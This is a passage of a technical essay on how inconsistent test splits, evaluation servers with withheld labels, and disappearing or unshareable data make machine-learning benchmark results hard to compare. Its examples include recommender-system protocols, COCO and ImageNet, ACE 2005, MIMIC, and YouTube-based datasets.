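| Random hold-out | 35.8% | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 3, 9 |
| Random leave-one-out | 21.2% | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Temporal leave-one-out | 14.5% | 1–8 | 9 | 10 |
| Temporal hold-out, per person | 12.3%, with the next row | 1–7 | 8 | 9, 10 |
| Temporal hold-out, one date for everyone | | 1–6 | 7 | 8–10 |
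| Fixed or inherited | 8.4% | as in the published list | as in the list | as in the list |
| Hybrid or custom (here, test by date and validation at random) | 4.1% | 1, 2, 4–8 | 3 | 9, 10 |
| Not declared | 3.7% | unknown | unknown | unknown |

**Random hold-out** ignores the dates. In the example, the model learns from a film Clara watched in October and then has to predict one she watched in March. That is reasonable if the task is to fill in gaps in a record of people's tastes, but it isn't a forecast. Some teams draw the test films from each person's history, as in the table, and others draw them from the whole log at once. If the second method sets aside 20% of the log for testing, about 11% of people with ten films would have none in the test set.

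**Random leave-one-out** holds out one random film per person. The model usually ranks that film against films the person has not watched. Many teams use a random sample of those unwatched films instead of the full catalogue, which makes the task easier. Mancino and colleagues point out that this sampling is a separate choice from the split and also affects the score.

**Temporal leave-one-out** holds out the last film each person watched for testing, and often the one before it for validation. This suits systems that predict what someone will do next. But people's last films fall on different dates. If another viewer, Dana, joined in December, most of her films would be in the training data, and a model could learn from them which films were popular in December before predicting what Clara watched in October.

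**Temporal hold-out** has the same weakness if a team applies it person by person, but not if everyone has the same cut-off date. According to Mancino and colleagues, a shared cut-off comes closest to real use, where a company trains on everything up to today and recommends films for tomorrow. However, the test period may contain many new people and films for which the model has little data.

**Fixed and inherited splits** can follow any of these rules, and later teams may not know which.

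The protocols also differ in whether another team can recreate the split from a description. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people with ten films each. Random leave-one-out has 10 to the power of 1,000 possible test sets, and two teams that draw their own would pick the same film for only about 100 people. Temporal leave-one-out has one possible test set if each person's films all have different dates, so a paper can describe the split in a sentence. Random leave-one-out is more common, even though a paper that uses it has to publish a list of the test films for others to recreate the split.

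Temporal leave-one-out still leaves some choices open. If Clara rated three films in one sitting and the log gives them the same time, the "last" one depends on how the program breaks ties. Teams also disagree about whether to keep films and people that appear in the test set but not in training. Many drop them because some methods cannot handle them. If film 10 was a new release that nobody else had watched earlier, a team that applies this filter removes it from the test set, while a team that also wants to measure how well the model handles new films keeps it. Mancino and colleagues therefore conclude that two experiments with the same protocol label are not necessarily equivalent.

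### How often two papers use the same protocol

The shares in the table allow a rough estimate of how often two results could be comparable at all. The chance that two randomly drawn pairings both fall into a given protocol family is the square of that family's share, and the squares for the six declared families add up to about 22%. So roughly four times out of five, the two results come from different families, or at least one has no declared protocol.

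This overall figure is somewhat unfair, because researchers in different areas are not trying to beat each other's scores. Mancino and colleagues also give the shares for each area, so the same calculation can be done area by area. In the per-area shares, they group fixed, inherited, hybrid and custom splits into one family.

| Research area | Most common family | Its share | Chance that two pairings match |
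|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential (predicts the next item) | Temporal leave-one-out | 75% | 58% |
| Session-based (uses one visit to a site) | Temporal hold-out | 65% | 45% |
| Collaborative filtering (uses similar people's tastes) | Random hold-out | 45% | 33% |
| Graph-based (treats people and items as a network) | Fixed, inherited, hybrid or custom | 30% | 24% |
| Based on large language models | Temporal leave-one-out | 35% | 22% |

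These percentages overstate how often papers use the same split, because two papers in the same family can still use different splits. Each dataset in a paper also counts separately, so papers with more datasets have more weight. The survey covers papers published from 2001 to 2024 that appeared in 11 well-cited review articles, and it may not represent less prominent work.

Still, areas differ widely. Research on sequential recommendation has mostly settled on one protocol, and only 2% of its pairings leave the protocol undeclared. In work based on large language models, 10% of pairings have no declared protocol, and no family of protocols has a majority. Mancino and colleagues link this to the area's youth. They link the large share of fixed and custom splits in graph-based recommendation to the reuse of data pipelines from influential earlier papers, but because the two kinds of split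 are counted together, the share doesn't show how many were inherited.

Temporal protocols have become more common since about 2016. Part of the increase may come from the growth of sequential and session-based research, which used them from the start, rather than from researchers in other areas switching to them.

### Papers that do not report their split

Another review found a much higher rate of missing information, though it covered papers on reproducibility, where one would expect better reporting. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) analysed 50 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 for the reproducibility track of RecSys, the field's main conference. Of these, 29 did not report what type of split they used. Another 11 used random splits, the most common type among the papers that reported one.

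The figure of 29 overstates the problem somewhat. The conference widened the track in 2023, and 19 of the 50 papers present a resource, such as a dataset or a software library, or survey other work. Some of those had no experiment that needed a split. The other 31 papers compare or re-examine methods. Even if none of the 19 reported a split type, at least 10 of these 31, about a third, also did not report one.

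Mancino and colleagues found only 3.7% in the wider literature. The two reviews counted different things, which probably explains part of the gap. Mancino and colleagues counted paper-dataset pairs and used "not declared" for protocols they could not reliably reconstruct, while Said and Bellogín recorded whether a paper reported its split type. A paper might omit the split from its text but specify it in its published code, where someone reading only the paper would not see it.

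Said and Bellogín note that some papers also leave unclear which dataset they split, naming only "MovieLens" or "Amazon", each of which covers several datasets.

### Should every paper use the same protocol?

*Time to Split* found that the ranking of recommender models regularly changed with the splitting rule. Mancino and colleagues still argue against asking everyone to use the same rule. They think a protocol defines the question that an experiment answers, and that different uses of a recommender system raise different questions. A researcher testing whether a method can recover missing ratings doesn't need to take dates into account, but a shop that wants to predict next week's purchases needs a test that gives the model no data from the week it predicts. Some datasets have no reliable dates, which rules out temporal protocols.

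This argument seems right but incomplete. A single protocol for the whole field would make scores comparable, but it would test many papers' methods on the wrong task. It would also favour methods that suit it. A random split, for example, does not reward a method for following changes in taste.

But differences between tasks explain only part of the variety in splits. Within collaborative filtering, 45% of pairings use random hold-out and 35% use random leave-one-out. Both measure how well a model fills in unseen data, not how well it predicts the future. Using two protocols for such similar purposes makes results harder to compare and brings little benefit.

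Without an official split, authors can also pick the protocol that favours their method. A reader cannot easily tell whether a team chose a temporal split because its task involves predicting the future or because its model ranked higher on that split. The risk is smaller if researchers working on a task agree on a protocol before anyone knows which methods it favours.

Prechelt took a similar position on neural networks in 1995. He wanted researchers to standardise their experiments so that they could compare results "just by numbers", but he thought benchmarks would have to evolve and that anyone with a good argument for changing a standard should get a hearing. He objected to changing the setup without a need. By that test, the move from random to temporal splits for predicting future behaviour is justified. Ravi and Larochelle also had a need if they could not obtain the original class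 list. Drawing a new random split of a dataset when a team could download an existing one is usually not justified unless the team also reruns the older methods on the new split.

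## Test sets with withheld labels

A dataset with a careful official split can still end up with several unofficial ones, often because its makers withhold the test labels. Researchers can then score a model on the official test set only through the organisers. For other evaluations, they build their own test sets from the labelled data, and these may differ between teams.

### How an evaluation server works

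Organisers can publish the test items with their labels, publish only the items, or publish neither and run the entrants' programs themselves. Publishing the labels is convenient, but anyone can then train on them. Running the programs is the most secure option, but the organisers have to pay for the computing. Many competitions publish only the items and use an evaluation server to score the entrants' predictions.

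*Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes an evaluation server for COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. A team downloads the test images, runs its model on its own machines and uploads a file of generated captions. The server compares each generated caption with the withheld human captions for the same image and returns the team's scores on several metrics. One metric, BLEU-4, measures how many sequences of up to four words in the generated captions also occur in the human captions.

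Chen and colleagues kept the test captions private to reduce the risk of overfitting. They also wanted everyone's scores to come from the same code, because different implementations of the same captioning metric often give different results.

Even an evaluation server can return more than one score for the same metric. Every COCO test image has at least five human captions, and 5,000 randomly chosen ones have 40. As a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected one extra caption per test image and scored it as if a model had written it. Its BLEU-4 was 21.7 against five captions and 47.1 against 40, because a sentence is more likely to share phrases with a larger set. A paper that compares its results with a score from the COCO leaderboard has to use the column with the same number of reference captions.

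An evaluation server fixes the test items, their labels and the metric, but not the training data. The COCO rules let entrants train on the validation images as well as the training images before they caption the test images. The validation set is about half the size of the training set, so one model scored on the server may have trained on about 50% more images than another.

Other organisers restrict the data that teams may use. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (2026), a benchmark paper on tracking people and objects across several cameras, reports that teams competing for awards may not label the test set by hand or use private data. A server cannot check this from the predictions alone. The organisers also expect the top teams to release their code or enough detail for others to audit the results.

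### Limits on submissions

A server has to limit how often each team can submit, because every score it returns reveals something about the labels. Suppose a test has 400 items and two classes, and the server returns the exact accuracy. A team could change one answer, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether the accuracy rose or fell by 0.25 percentage points. After about 400 submissions, the team would know every label.

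A team can also inflate its score without cheating by submitting many variants and reporting the best. In the earlier example of 100 equally good variants and 1,000 test items, the best one scored about two points too high by chance. With only three variants, the best would score about 0.8 points too high. With 100 variants and 100,000 items, it would score only about a quarter of a point too high, so a benchmark with a large test set can allow more submissions.

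Limits on submissions vary widely. *Assessment of algorithms for mitosis detection in breast cancer histopathology images* (2014) reports a limit of three per participant in a contest to find dividing cells in tissue images. The COCO captioning challenge of 2015 allowed five per group. ImageNet's organisers allowed two a week, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and kept their server open after each contest. The contests in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025) allowed one to three a day, and in the last week each team could see only its own results.

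Some organisers also score only part of the test set while a contest is running. For the multi-camera benchmark in 2024, the server scored submissions on a random half of the hidden test set until the deadline, and the organisers then computed the final ranking on all of it. Tuning a model to that half would therefore help a team less in the final ranking.

These limits apply to each account, and a team can open several accounts. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025), a retrospective by the organisers of a contest series, mentions signs that some competitors did so. The organisers could not prove it and took no action.

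### Why researchers still need a local test set

Submission limits protect a hidden test set, but they also make it unsuitable for most of the experiments in a paper. Papers usually include ablations, which remove one component of a method at a time to see how much each contributes. A method with six components needs seven versions, including the full method, and training each version three times gives 21 models to score. The COCO challenge allows only five submissions, so most of these models could not be scored on its test set.

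The server also computes only the metrics its organisers chose. *SPICE* (2016) introduced a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in two captions. Its authors had no access to the COCO test captions, so the COCO organisers ran the metric's code on the challenge entries for them. Most teams can't expect that much help, so they normally need images whose captions they can read if they want to report a newer metric.

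A team cannot run McNemar's test on the totals that a server returns. Even if it keeps its own predictions, it cannot tell which of them were correct without the labels.

An evaluation server works only as long as someone maintains it. If it closes and the organisers do not publish the labels, nobody can add a new score to the old leaderboard.

Researchers sometimes avoid these problems by using an older edition of the benchmark. PASCAL VOC, a series of image-recognition contests, published the test labels for its 2007 edition but not for 2012. According to *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), the 2007 edition has about 10,000 labelled images, and the 2012 edition has roughly twice as many, but its test scores are available only from the official server. If no older edition is suitable, researchers have to hold out part of the published training or validation data as a test set.

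### COCO captions and the Karpathy split

COCO's official caption split has 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. The organisers published captions for the training and validation images, along with code for scoring captions locally on the validation images. They asked teams reporting validation scores to use the validation images only for tuning. This left teams with no local test set except the images they had used for tuning.

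Karpathy and Li (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, made their own by setting aside 5,000 images for validation and 5,000 for testing. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists the result in full:

| Part of the Karpathy split | Images | Official part they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 82,783 | Training |
| Validation | 5,000 | Validation |
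| Test | 5,000 | Validation |
| Remaining images ("restval") | 30,504 | Validation |

The images in the last row have no fixed role. Karpathy and Li mention 113,000 training images, so they evidently added these images to the training set, and many later papers did the same. That gives 113,287 training images, 37% more than the official training part. Two papers can therefore both correctly report results on the Karpathy test images after training on different amounts of data.

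Other groups made different substitutes. A team at Google reserved 4,000 random images from the official validation part as its test set. If Karpathy and Li also chose their images at random, the two test sets would share only about 500 images. The larger Karpathy training set, which includes the 30,504 remaining validation images, would contain about 3,000 of Google's 4,000 test images, so nobody could fairly score a model trained on it on Google's test set without retraining the model.

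Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) complained in *Show, Attend and Tell* of "the lack of standardized splits" for COCO and Flickr30k, a smaller caption dataset. They adopted Karpathy and Li's split because it was public, and marked which competing scores in their results table came from other splits. They wrote that, in their experience, different splits did not substantially change overall performance.

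This was a judgement from experience, and some comparisons in Xu and colleagues' table are too close to rely on it. On COCO, the two versions of their method had BLEU-4 scores of 24.3 and 25.0, and Google's model, tested on a different split, had 24.6. A half-point change from the split alone could reverse either comparison. The Google score also came from several models combined, which usually helps, while Xu and colleagues used a single model. On BLEU-1, which counts single words, their better version led by 71.8 to 66.6, so a small effect of the split would matter much less.

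Researchers gradually settled on one substitute, the 5,000/5,000 Karpathy split, which they inherited from earlier work and use almost as if it were official. *Image Captioning with Object Detection and Localization* (2017) used it explicitly to make its results comparable with those of other methods. In 2021, *From Show to Tell*, a survey of captioning research by Stefanini, Cornia and colleagues, reported that most of the literature used the split.

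### Two test sizes for image-text retrieval

Researchers also use the Karpathy split for retrieval, where a model finds the caption for a given image or the image for a given caption. The standard metric is Recall@K, the percentage of searches in which a correct item appears among the first K results. This score depends heavily on how many items the model searches.

Karpathy and Li knew of no earlier retrieval results on COCO, so they reported two sets of scores for future comparisons, one on 1,000 test images and one on all 5,000.

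| Searching for a caption, given an image | 1,000 test images | 5,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Recall@5 | 69.9% | 39.2% |
| Recall@10 | 80.5% | 52.0% |

Each image has five captions, so the model searches 5,000 captions when the test set has 1,000 images and 25,000 when it has 5,000. The same method's Recall@1 falls by more than half on the larger set.

Both sizes were still in use when Rao, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce 11 retrieval methods (*Where Does the Performance Improvement Come From?*, 2022). Scoring on all 5,000 images takes a long time, so some papers divide them into five groups of 1,000 and average the results. Rao and colleagues point out that the groups were not chosen at random, which makes the averages less credible. A "1K" score can also come from a single set of 1,000 images, as it did for Karpathy and Li.

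They found a second problem in the training data. Most of the methods were said to follow the Karpathy split, but almost all added validation data to the training set to get higher test scores. "Validation data" could mean the 30,504 remaining images or the 5,000 validation images. Adding the remaining images makes the training sets unequal, but a team can still choose its settings on the 5,000 validation images. If it also trains on those, the only labelled images left for choosing settings are those in the test set.

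Rao and colleagues trained six methods ten times each on Flickr30k, changing only the random seed, and the scores of the least stable method varied by about ten points. Many papers don't explain their test procedure, and Rao and colleagues suspect that some report the best of many runs. If one method scores five points higher than another, the difference may be due to chance.

### ImageNet's validation set

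The best-known validation set used in place of a test set is ImageNet's. The 2012 contest version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The test labels are secret, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images and call it ImageNet accuracy.

Papers were already reporting validation-set results in place of test results during the contests. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks, used the validation set as the test set for most of its experiments and sent only some results to the official server. *Evolutionary Neural Cascade Search across Supernetworks* (2022) calls reporting on the validation set "established practice".

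Nearly every paper tests on the same 50,000 validation images. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is only 0.18 percentage points, so chance affects scores less than on most test sets. But because the validation set is now used for testing, each team has to decide what to use for tuning instead.

*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) takes 50,000 images out of the training set, leaving 1,231,167. The 2022 paper on cascades could not do this because it started from networks already trained on every training image. It instead used 20,683 images from ImageNetV2, a newer collection that imitates the original. Other researchers tune on the official validation images and then report their score on the same images.

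In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the paper that introduced ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues (2019) note that this last practice could cause adaptive overfitting, meaning gains that come from choosing methods by their score on the test set itself. Holding out training images avoids that problem, but a team then tunes on somewhat different data from the images it will be tested on, because the official validation images all come from Flickr and the training images come from more than one source.

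For ImageNet's object detection task, some researchers divided the validation set instead. The official split has 395,918 training images, 20,121 validation images and 40,152 test images, and the validation images resemble the test images more closely than the training images do. *DeepID-Net* (2014) describes splitting the validation set in two, one part for training the model and the other for checking it. One team can therefore train on images that another team uses for validation.

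### The KITTI splits

KITTI is a collection of recordings made from a car driving around the German city of Karlsruhe. One of its two widely used unofficial splits is for detecting cars, pedestrians and cyclists in three dimensions. The organisers published 7,481 labelled images and withheld the labels of another 7,518. Researchers commonly divide the labelled images into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation, and report most of their detailed comparisons on the validation images. The models in these comparisons are trained on about half of the labelled data, while a team that submits to the official server can train on all of it.

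The other is the Eigen split, which David Eigen's team made in 2014 for estimating depth, the distance from the camera to each point in a photograph. The team needed its own test set, of 697 images, because KITTI had no official test for estimating depth from a single image. The organisers added one in 2017, with withheld labels and a server, but researchers continued to use the 697 images. A team that switched entirely to the official test would have had to rerun older methods to compare its results with theirs.

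### After the competition ends

After a contest ends, the organisers can keep the labels secret and leave the server running, so that new scores remain comparable with the old ones, at least in test set and metric. The mitosis contest reopened its website to new entries after its workshop, and the servers for the 2024 and 2025 multi-camera contests were still open in 2026.

Organizers can instead publish the labels, as Amjad, Zhila and colleagues (2021) did after running two contests on classifying Urdu tweets, described in *Overview of Abusive and Threatening Language Detection in Urdu at FIRE 2021*. During the contests, entrants had all the test tweets without labels but saw their scores only on a "public" part. They saw their scores on the "private" part at the end.

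| Contest | Training tweets | Public test tweets | Private test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | 2,400 | 400 | 700 |
| Threatening language | 6,000 | 1,000 | 2,950 |

Some scores and ranks changed between the public and private parts, as one would expect with test sets this small. An accuracy of 80% measured on 400 tweets would have a standard error of 2 percentage points.

Amjad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can now divide the tweets differently, but recommend keeping the original split for a fair comparison with the contest results. They had withheld an unusually large share of the data, 40% in the threatening-language contest, to make the test more representative. A team that splits all 9,950 tweets from that contest in the usual 80/20 ratio would train on 7,960, a third more than the entrants had, and a higher score could come from the extra training data.

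Keeping the original split solves this problem but doesn't recreate the conditions of the contest. The entrants had no test labels and only limited feedback, whereas a later team can score every variant on the full test set as often as it likes. Its best score will tend to be too high, which is what the organisers withheld the labels to prevent. Anyone comparing a later score with the contest results should check whether the team chose its settings without using the test labels.

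### Is withholding the labels worth it?

Withholding test labels is probably worthwhile for a contest. Entrants have a strong incentive to win, the contest lasts only a few weeks or months, and the organisers need a ranking they can defend. Hidden labels make it much harder to train on the answers, and scoring entries on a server ensures that everyone's score comes from the same code.

The case for withholding labels is weaker for a benchmark that researchers will use for years. Hidden labels protect only the scores that teams obtain from the evaluation server. In image captioning, most published comparisons use 5,000 images whose captions are public, so withholding the captions of the 40,775 official test images doesn't protect those comparisons. The same is true of ImageNet accuracy measured on the validation set.

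Substitute test sets can still give reliable rankings if researchers agree on one. Five captioning methods from 2015 and 2016 have published BLEU-4 scores on both the Karpathy test images and the official COCO server, and rank in the same order on both. However, a method's score differed between the two by up to 2.7 points, more than the gap between some of the methods. The sample is small, and teams sometimes entered a stronger combination of models on the server than they tested locally. But the results suggest that comparing methods within either test set is much safer than comparing a local score with a server score.

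The organisers could have avoided most of the inconsistency by publishing a labelled local test set alongside the hidden one. COCO's makers could have set aside 5,000 validation images themselves and specified whether teams could train on the rest. Researchers would still have tuned their methods on the local test set to some extent, but testing on the hidden set would have exposed methods that did well locally and poorly on the server.

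## Data that cannot be shared or has disappeared

A team may be able to get only some of a dataset's items, or none. Licences and privacy rules can stop researchers from sharing the data they used. Items also disappear from the websites that host them, and creators sometimes withdraw a whole dataset. As a result, two teams can use the same split and still test on different items.

### Paid licences

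ACE 2005 is a collection of annotated texts, mostly news, for testing event extraction. A program has to find each event that a text mentions and name its type (event detection), then find the people, places and things involved (the event's arguments). The word that signals an event, such as "execution", is its trigger.

The collection is behind a paywall, so researchers can share only the scripts that process the data, not the processed files (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2023, *TextEE*). A second team has to buy the original texts and annotations, choose a script and run it.

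In *The Devil is in the Details*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 116 papers on event extraction from 2015 to 2022. About 70% of the papers used the English part of ACE 2005. They found three scripts that several groups had used, and each produces a different dataset.

| Script | Share of papers | Triggers | Arguments | Types of argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-DYGIE | 14% | 5,055 | 6,040 | 22 |
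| ACE-OneIE | 19% | 5,311 | 8,055 | 22 |
| ACE-Full | 4% | 5,349 | 9,683 | 35 |
| Unspecified, or used in one paper only | 63% | | | |

ACE-DYGIE leaves out multi-word triggers. Only ACE-Full keeps times and values as arguments, so it has 13 more argument types than the other two. The scripts also use different software to split the text into sentences and words. 61% of the papers neither name a script nor release their own, so a reader cannot tell which version of the data each paper used.

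Peng and colleagues then reran published methods, changing only the script. They measured F1, which combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of true events it finds. The table applies the changes they measured in event detection to two of the methods, BERT+CRF, which labels a text word by word, and Text2Event, which writes out the events it finds.

| Script | BERT+CRF | Text2Event |
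|---|---|---|
| Each method's original script | 72.1 (ACE-Full) | 69.5 (ACE-DYGIE) |
| ACE-DYGIE for both | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| ACE-OneIE for both | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| ACE-Full for both | 72.1 | 74.2 |

BERT+CRF appears to lead Text2Event by 2.6 points when each uses its original script, but Text2Event leads by 1.6 to 4.1 points when both use the same script, whichever script that is. Not every comparison would reverse like this, but shifts of three to six points were common in event detection. In argument extraction, switching to ACE-Full lowered one method's score by 15.2 points.

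Sharing a script doesn't guarantee the same data either. Huang and colleagues point out that different versions of one common Python package can split the same text into different words. For their benchmark, TextEE, they split the texts once and saved the position of every word. Their script loads these positions, so any team with a licence gets the same data. The positions are numbers and reveal none of the licensed text.

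For their TextEE benchmark, Huang and colleagues merged the labelled ACE 2005 data and made five new splits, because the usual processing left 33 event types in the training set but only 21 in the validation set. TextEE scores are comparable with each other but not with older ACE 2005 scores, so the team reran 14 existing methods.

### Medical records

MIMIC is a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with more than 50,000 admissions in its third version. Researchers can use it for free after completing training and signing an agreement not to share the records. A second team can therefore get the same database as the first, but it usually can't get the cohort, the group of patients that the first team selected.

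Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to rebuild the cohorts of 28 studies that predicted whether patients would die. In half of the 38 experiments those studies reported, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest gap in patient numbers was for a 2015 paper by Ghassemi and colleagues, which reported 10,202 patients, while its published criteria gave 21,969. All three researchers had helped to create the third version of MIMIC, so unfamiliarity with the data probably doesn't explain the gaps.

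The rebuilt cohorts were usually too large, which suggests that the original teams had excluded patients without saying so. Many papers did not state the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counts as an adult, or whether a second admission counts. Even a stated rule can be ambiguous. "Medical intensive care patients" could mean patients in the medical unit or patients under the care of its doctors, and these groups only partly overlap.

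A similar cohort size also doesn't show that a cohort was rebuilt correctly. One of the closest matches in size was a 2009 study by Hug and Szolovits, whose selection rules Hug had described in full in a PhD thesis. The study reported 10,066 patients, and the rebuilt cohort had 10,696. But 17.0% of the original patients died within the study's time limit, compared with 6.4% of the rebuilt cohort. Either many of the patients were different or the two teams defined the outcome differently.

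Johnson and colleagues also trained a plain, untuned logistic regression on each rebuilt cohort. In 64% of cases, it did at least as well as the original study's best published model. Differences between the cohorts may explain part of this result, since patients the original team excluded could be easier to predict. Because the cohorts don't match, nobody can tell how much of the difference in performance is due to the models.

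These results probably understate the problem in one way, because Johnson and colleagues dropped two studies whose criteria were too complex to reproduce, and overstate it in another, because they did not write to the original authors, who might have filled in the missing rules. Only three of the 28 papers had public code.

### Tweets

Many datasets built from the web contain only labels and a list of links or identifiers. Each team downloads the items itself and gets only those still available that day.

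Twitter's terms allowed researchers to share the identifiers of tweets but, except in small quantities, not the tweets themselves, so other teams had to download the tweets again from their identifiers. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) measured how many tweets were still available. Zubiaga had collected 147 million tweets about 30 events between 2012 and 2016, and tried to download them again in May 2016. Of these, 81.4% were still available, and for some of the older events the figure was below 70%.

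The surviving tweets used much the same words and hashtags as the originals. Statistical tests found no significant difference, though such tests can miss one. Follower counts, retweet counts and the set of authors had changed significantly. A team that classifies tweets by their text may therefore lose little except sample size, but a team that uses information about the authors has different inputs.

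Losses can be much higher. *EveTAR* (2017), which presents a collection of Arabic tweets for testing search engines, reports that about 40% of its labelled tweets were inaccessible in December 2016. Most were lost because the whole account had been suspended, deleted or made private. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) reports that 2–3% of tweets disappear within an hour of posting, so two teams that collect tweets about the same event at different speeds start with different data.

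Contests have this problem too, and Zubiaga cites some in which entrants could not retrieve 9% to 15% of the tweets. Organisers usually score everyone on the tweets still available when the contest closes. This keeps the contest's ranking fair, but a team that uses the data a year later has fewer tweets than the entrants did.

### Videos and sound

Kinetics is a family of DeepMind datasets for recognising human actions in ten-second YouTube clips. DeepMind publishes the address of each video and the start and end times of the clip. Two groups counted the clips that were still available, within a month of each other in 2020. *MoViNets* (2021), which introduces a set of video-recognition models, reports one count, and DeepMind's *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports the other.

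| Validation set | Clips at release | MoViNets count, 20 September 2020 | Makers' count, 14 October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 (released May 2017) | 20,000 | 17,686 | 18,059 |
| Kinetics-600 (released August 2018) | 30,000 | 27,764 | 28,366 |
| Kinetics-700 (released July 2019) | 35,000 | 33,567 | 34,056 |

The later count is higher in every row, so further deletions can't explain the gap. Some videos are blocked in certain countries, and YouTube often blocks bulk downloads, so the number of clips a team gets depends on when, where and how it downloads them.

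*MoViNets* puts the loss at about 4% a year. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (2020) estimates 5% and concludes that this makes fair comparison between methods impossible. The conclusion holds for scores copied from earlier papers, but a team can compare methods fairly by rerunning the older ones on its own copy of the data.

Losing training clips also matters. Smaira and colleagues trained one model on different numbers of clips per action, and its validation accuracy was 58.1% with 600 clips and 55.7% with 500. This suggests that a team that downloads Kinetics-400 after a tenth of the training clips have disappeared could easily score a point or more lower with an identical method. In *AViD Dataset*, Piergiovanni and Ryoo (2020) plot accuracy on Kinetics-400 over time, and it falls steadily as videos disappear.

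Audio datasets that draw on YouTube have similar losses. Google released AudioSet, about 2.1 million labelled ten-second clips, in 2017. By March 2024, about 18% of the clips had disappeared, according to *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024). The official evaluation set has 20,383 clips. *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning* (2023) used 17,065 of them, and *Dataset balancing can hurt model performance* (2023), published three months later, used 16,591.

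In April 2026, *Semantic Noise Reduction via Teacher-Guided Dual-Path Audio-Visual Representation Learning* reported that about 350,000 of roughly two million AudioSet clips were unobtainable. It excluded about 50,000 more for missing sound or damaged frames and ended up with a training set of 1,390,395. Those two losses would leave about 1.6 million clips, so some other step must have removed about 200,000. Readers could not rebuild the training set from this description.

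Papers have used test sets of different sizes for AudioCaps, a set of AudioSet clips with written captions. The official list has 975 test clips, of which one team obtained 866 for *Mitigating Audiovisual Mismatch in Visual-Guide Audio Captioning* (2025). *Omni-SID* (2026) notes that the paper on ImageBind, a model for images, text and sound, used 796. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) tests on 883 and reports that other papers used 957, 816 or private selections.

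Many of these papers measure retrieval, which is easier with a smaller pool of clips, as the two test sizes for COCO showed. *Fusion Embedding* concludes that the pool size doesn't matter, because a model scored 50.4% on 883 clips and 50.3% on a subset of 877. But that test removed only six clips, so it doesn't show how much scores differ between pools of 796 and 975.

Recent benchmarks can lose items before their papers appear. *CineMME* (2026), a test of how well models understand films and other videos, reports that 50 of its 975 YouTube sources were already unavailable in July 2026, four months before the paper appeared. Without those videos, 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions remained, but only 94.0% of the videos for a task in which models locate lines of dialogue.

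### Images

Datasets distributed as lists of image links also shrink as the links stop working. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of webpages from 2013 were inaccessible ten years later.

Some teams replace the missing items with others. Incidents1M, a collection of pictures of disasters and accidents, consists of labels and web addresses. To get exactly 100,000 of its images, *Theia* (2026) replaced each failed download with another from the 1.7 million addresses left on the list. This is harmless if the team only needs a large training set. But another team running the same program a year later would get a different set of 100,000 images, and the matching totals would hide the difference.

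### How missing items change a score

Suppose a test set has 20,000 linked items and loses 5% of those remaining each year. After five years, 0.95⁵ or about 77% remain, which is 15,476 items. The effect on a score depends on whether the lost items were harder or easier than the rest. If a model's accuracy was *a* on the full test set and *a*<sub>lost</sub> on the lost items, and a fraction *ℓ* has gone, its accuracy on what is left is

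$$a_{\text{left}} = \frac{a - \ell \, a_{\text{lost}}}{1 - \ell}$$

A model that scored 80% on the full set of 20,000 items got 16,000 right. If it scored 70% on the 4,524 lost items, about 3,167 of its correct answers were on those items. The other 12,833 were on the 15,476 remaining items, so its score on those is 82.9%.

| Accuracy on the lost items | Accuracy on the remaining items |
|---|---|
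| 70% | 82.9% |
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 77.1% |

In the first row, the model's score rises 2.9 points although the model itself has not changed. A new method that scores 82% on the remaining items would seem to beat the older model's published 80%, but the older model would score higher than 82% on the same items. If the items had disappeared at random, the score would typically change by only about 0.15 points.

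The size of the error depends on how much the lost items differ from the rest, and there is little evidence on that. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), which studies a huge list of web images, used measurements recorded before the images disappeared to compare 1,000 that failed to download with 1,000 that succeeded. On average, the failed images were larger, had more faces and matched their captions better, but the differences were slight. In AudioSet, the overall balance of sound types hardly changed, though the rarest type lost a larger share of its clips than the most common one.

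A ten-point gap between a model's accuracy on the lost items and on the full set is therefore probably unusual. A two-point gap would shift the score in the example by about 0.6 points, which is still as large as many published improvements. If the older team had released its model's answer to every item, the new team could rescore those answers on the 15,476 remaining items without needing the older model or the missing items.

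### Withdrawal

Makers can also take a whole dataset offline. The non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned web images. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on some of these captioned images.

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). LAION took the dataset down the same day. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added that European privacy law required such material to be deleted immediately. It also urged everyone with a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspected links.

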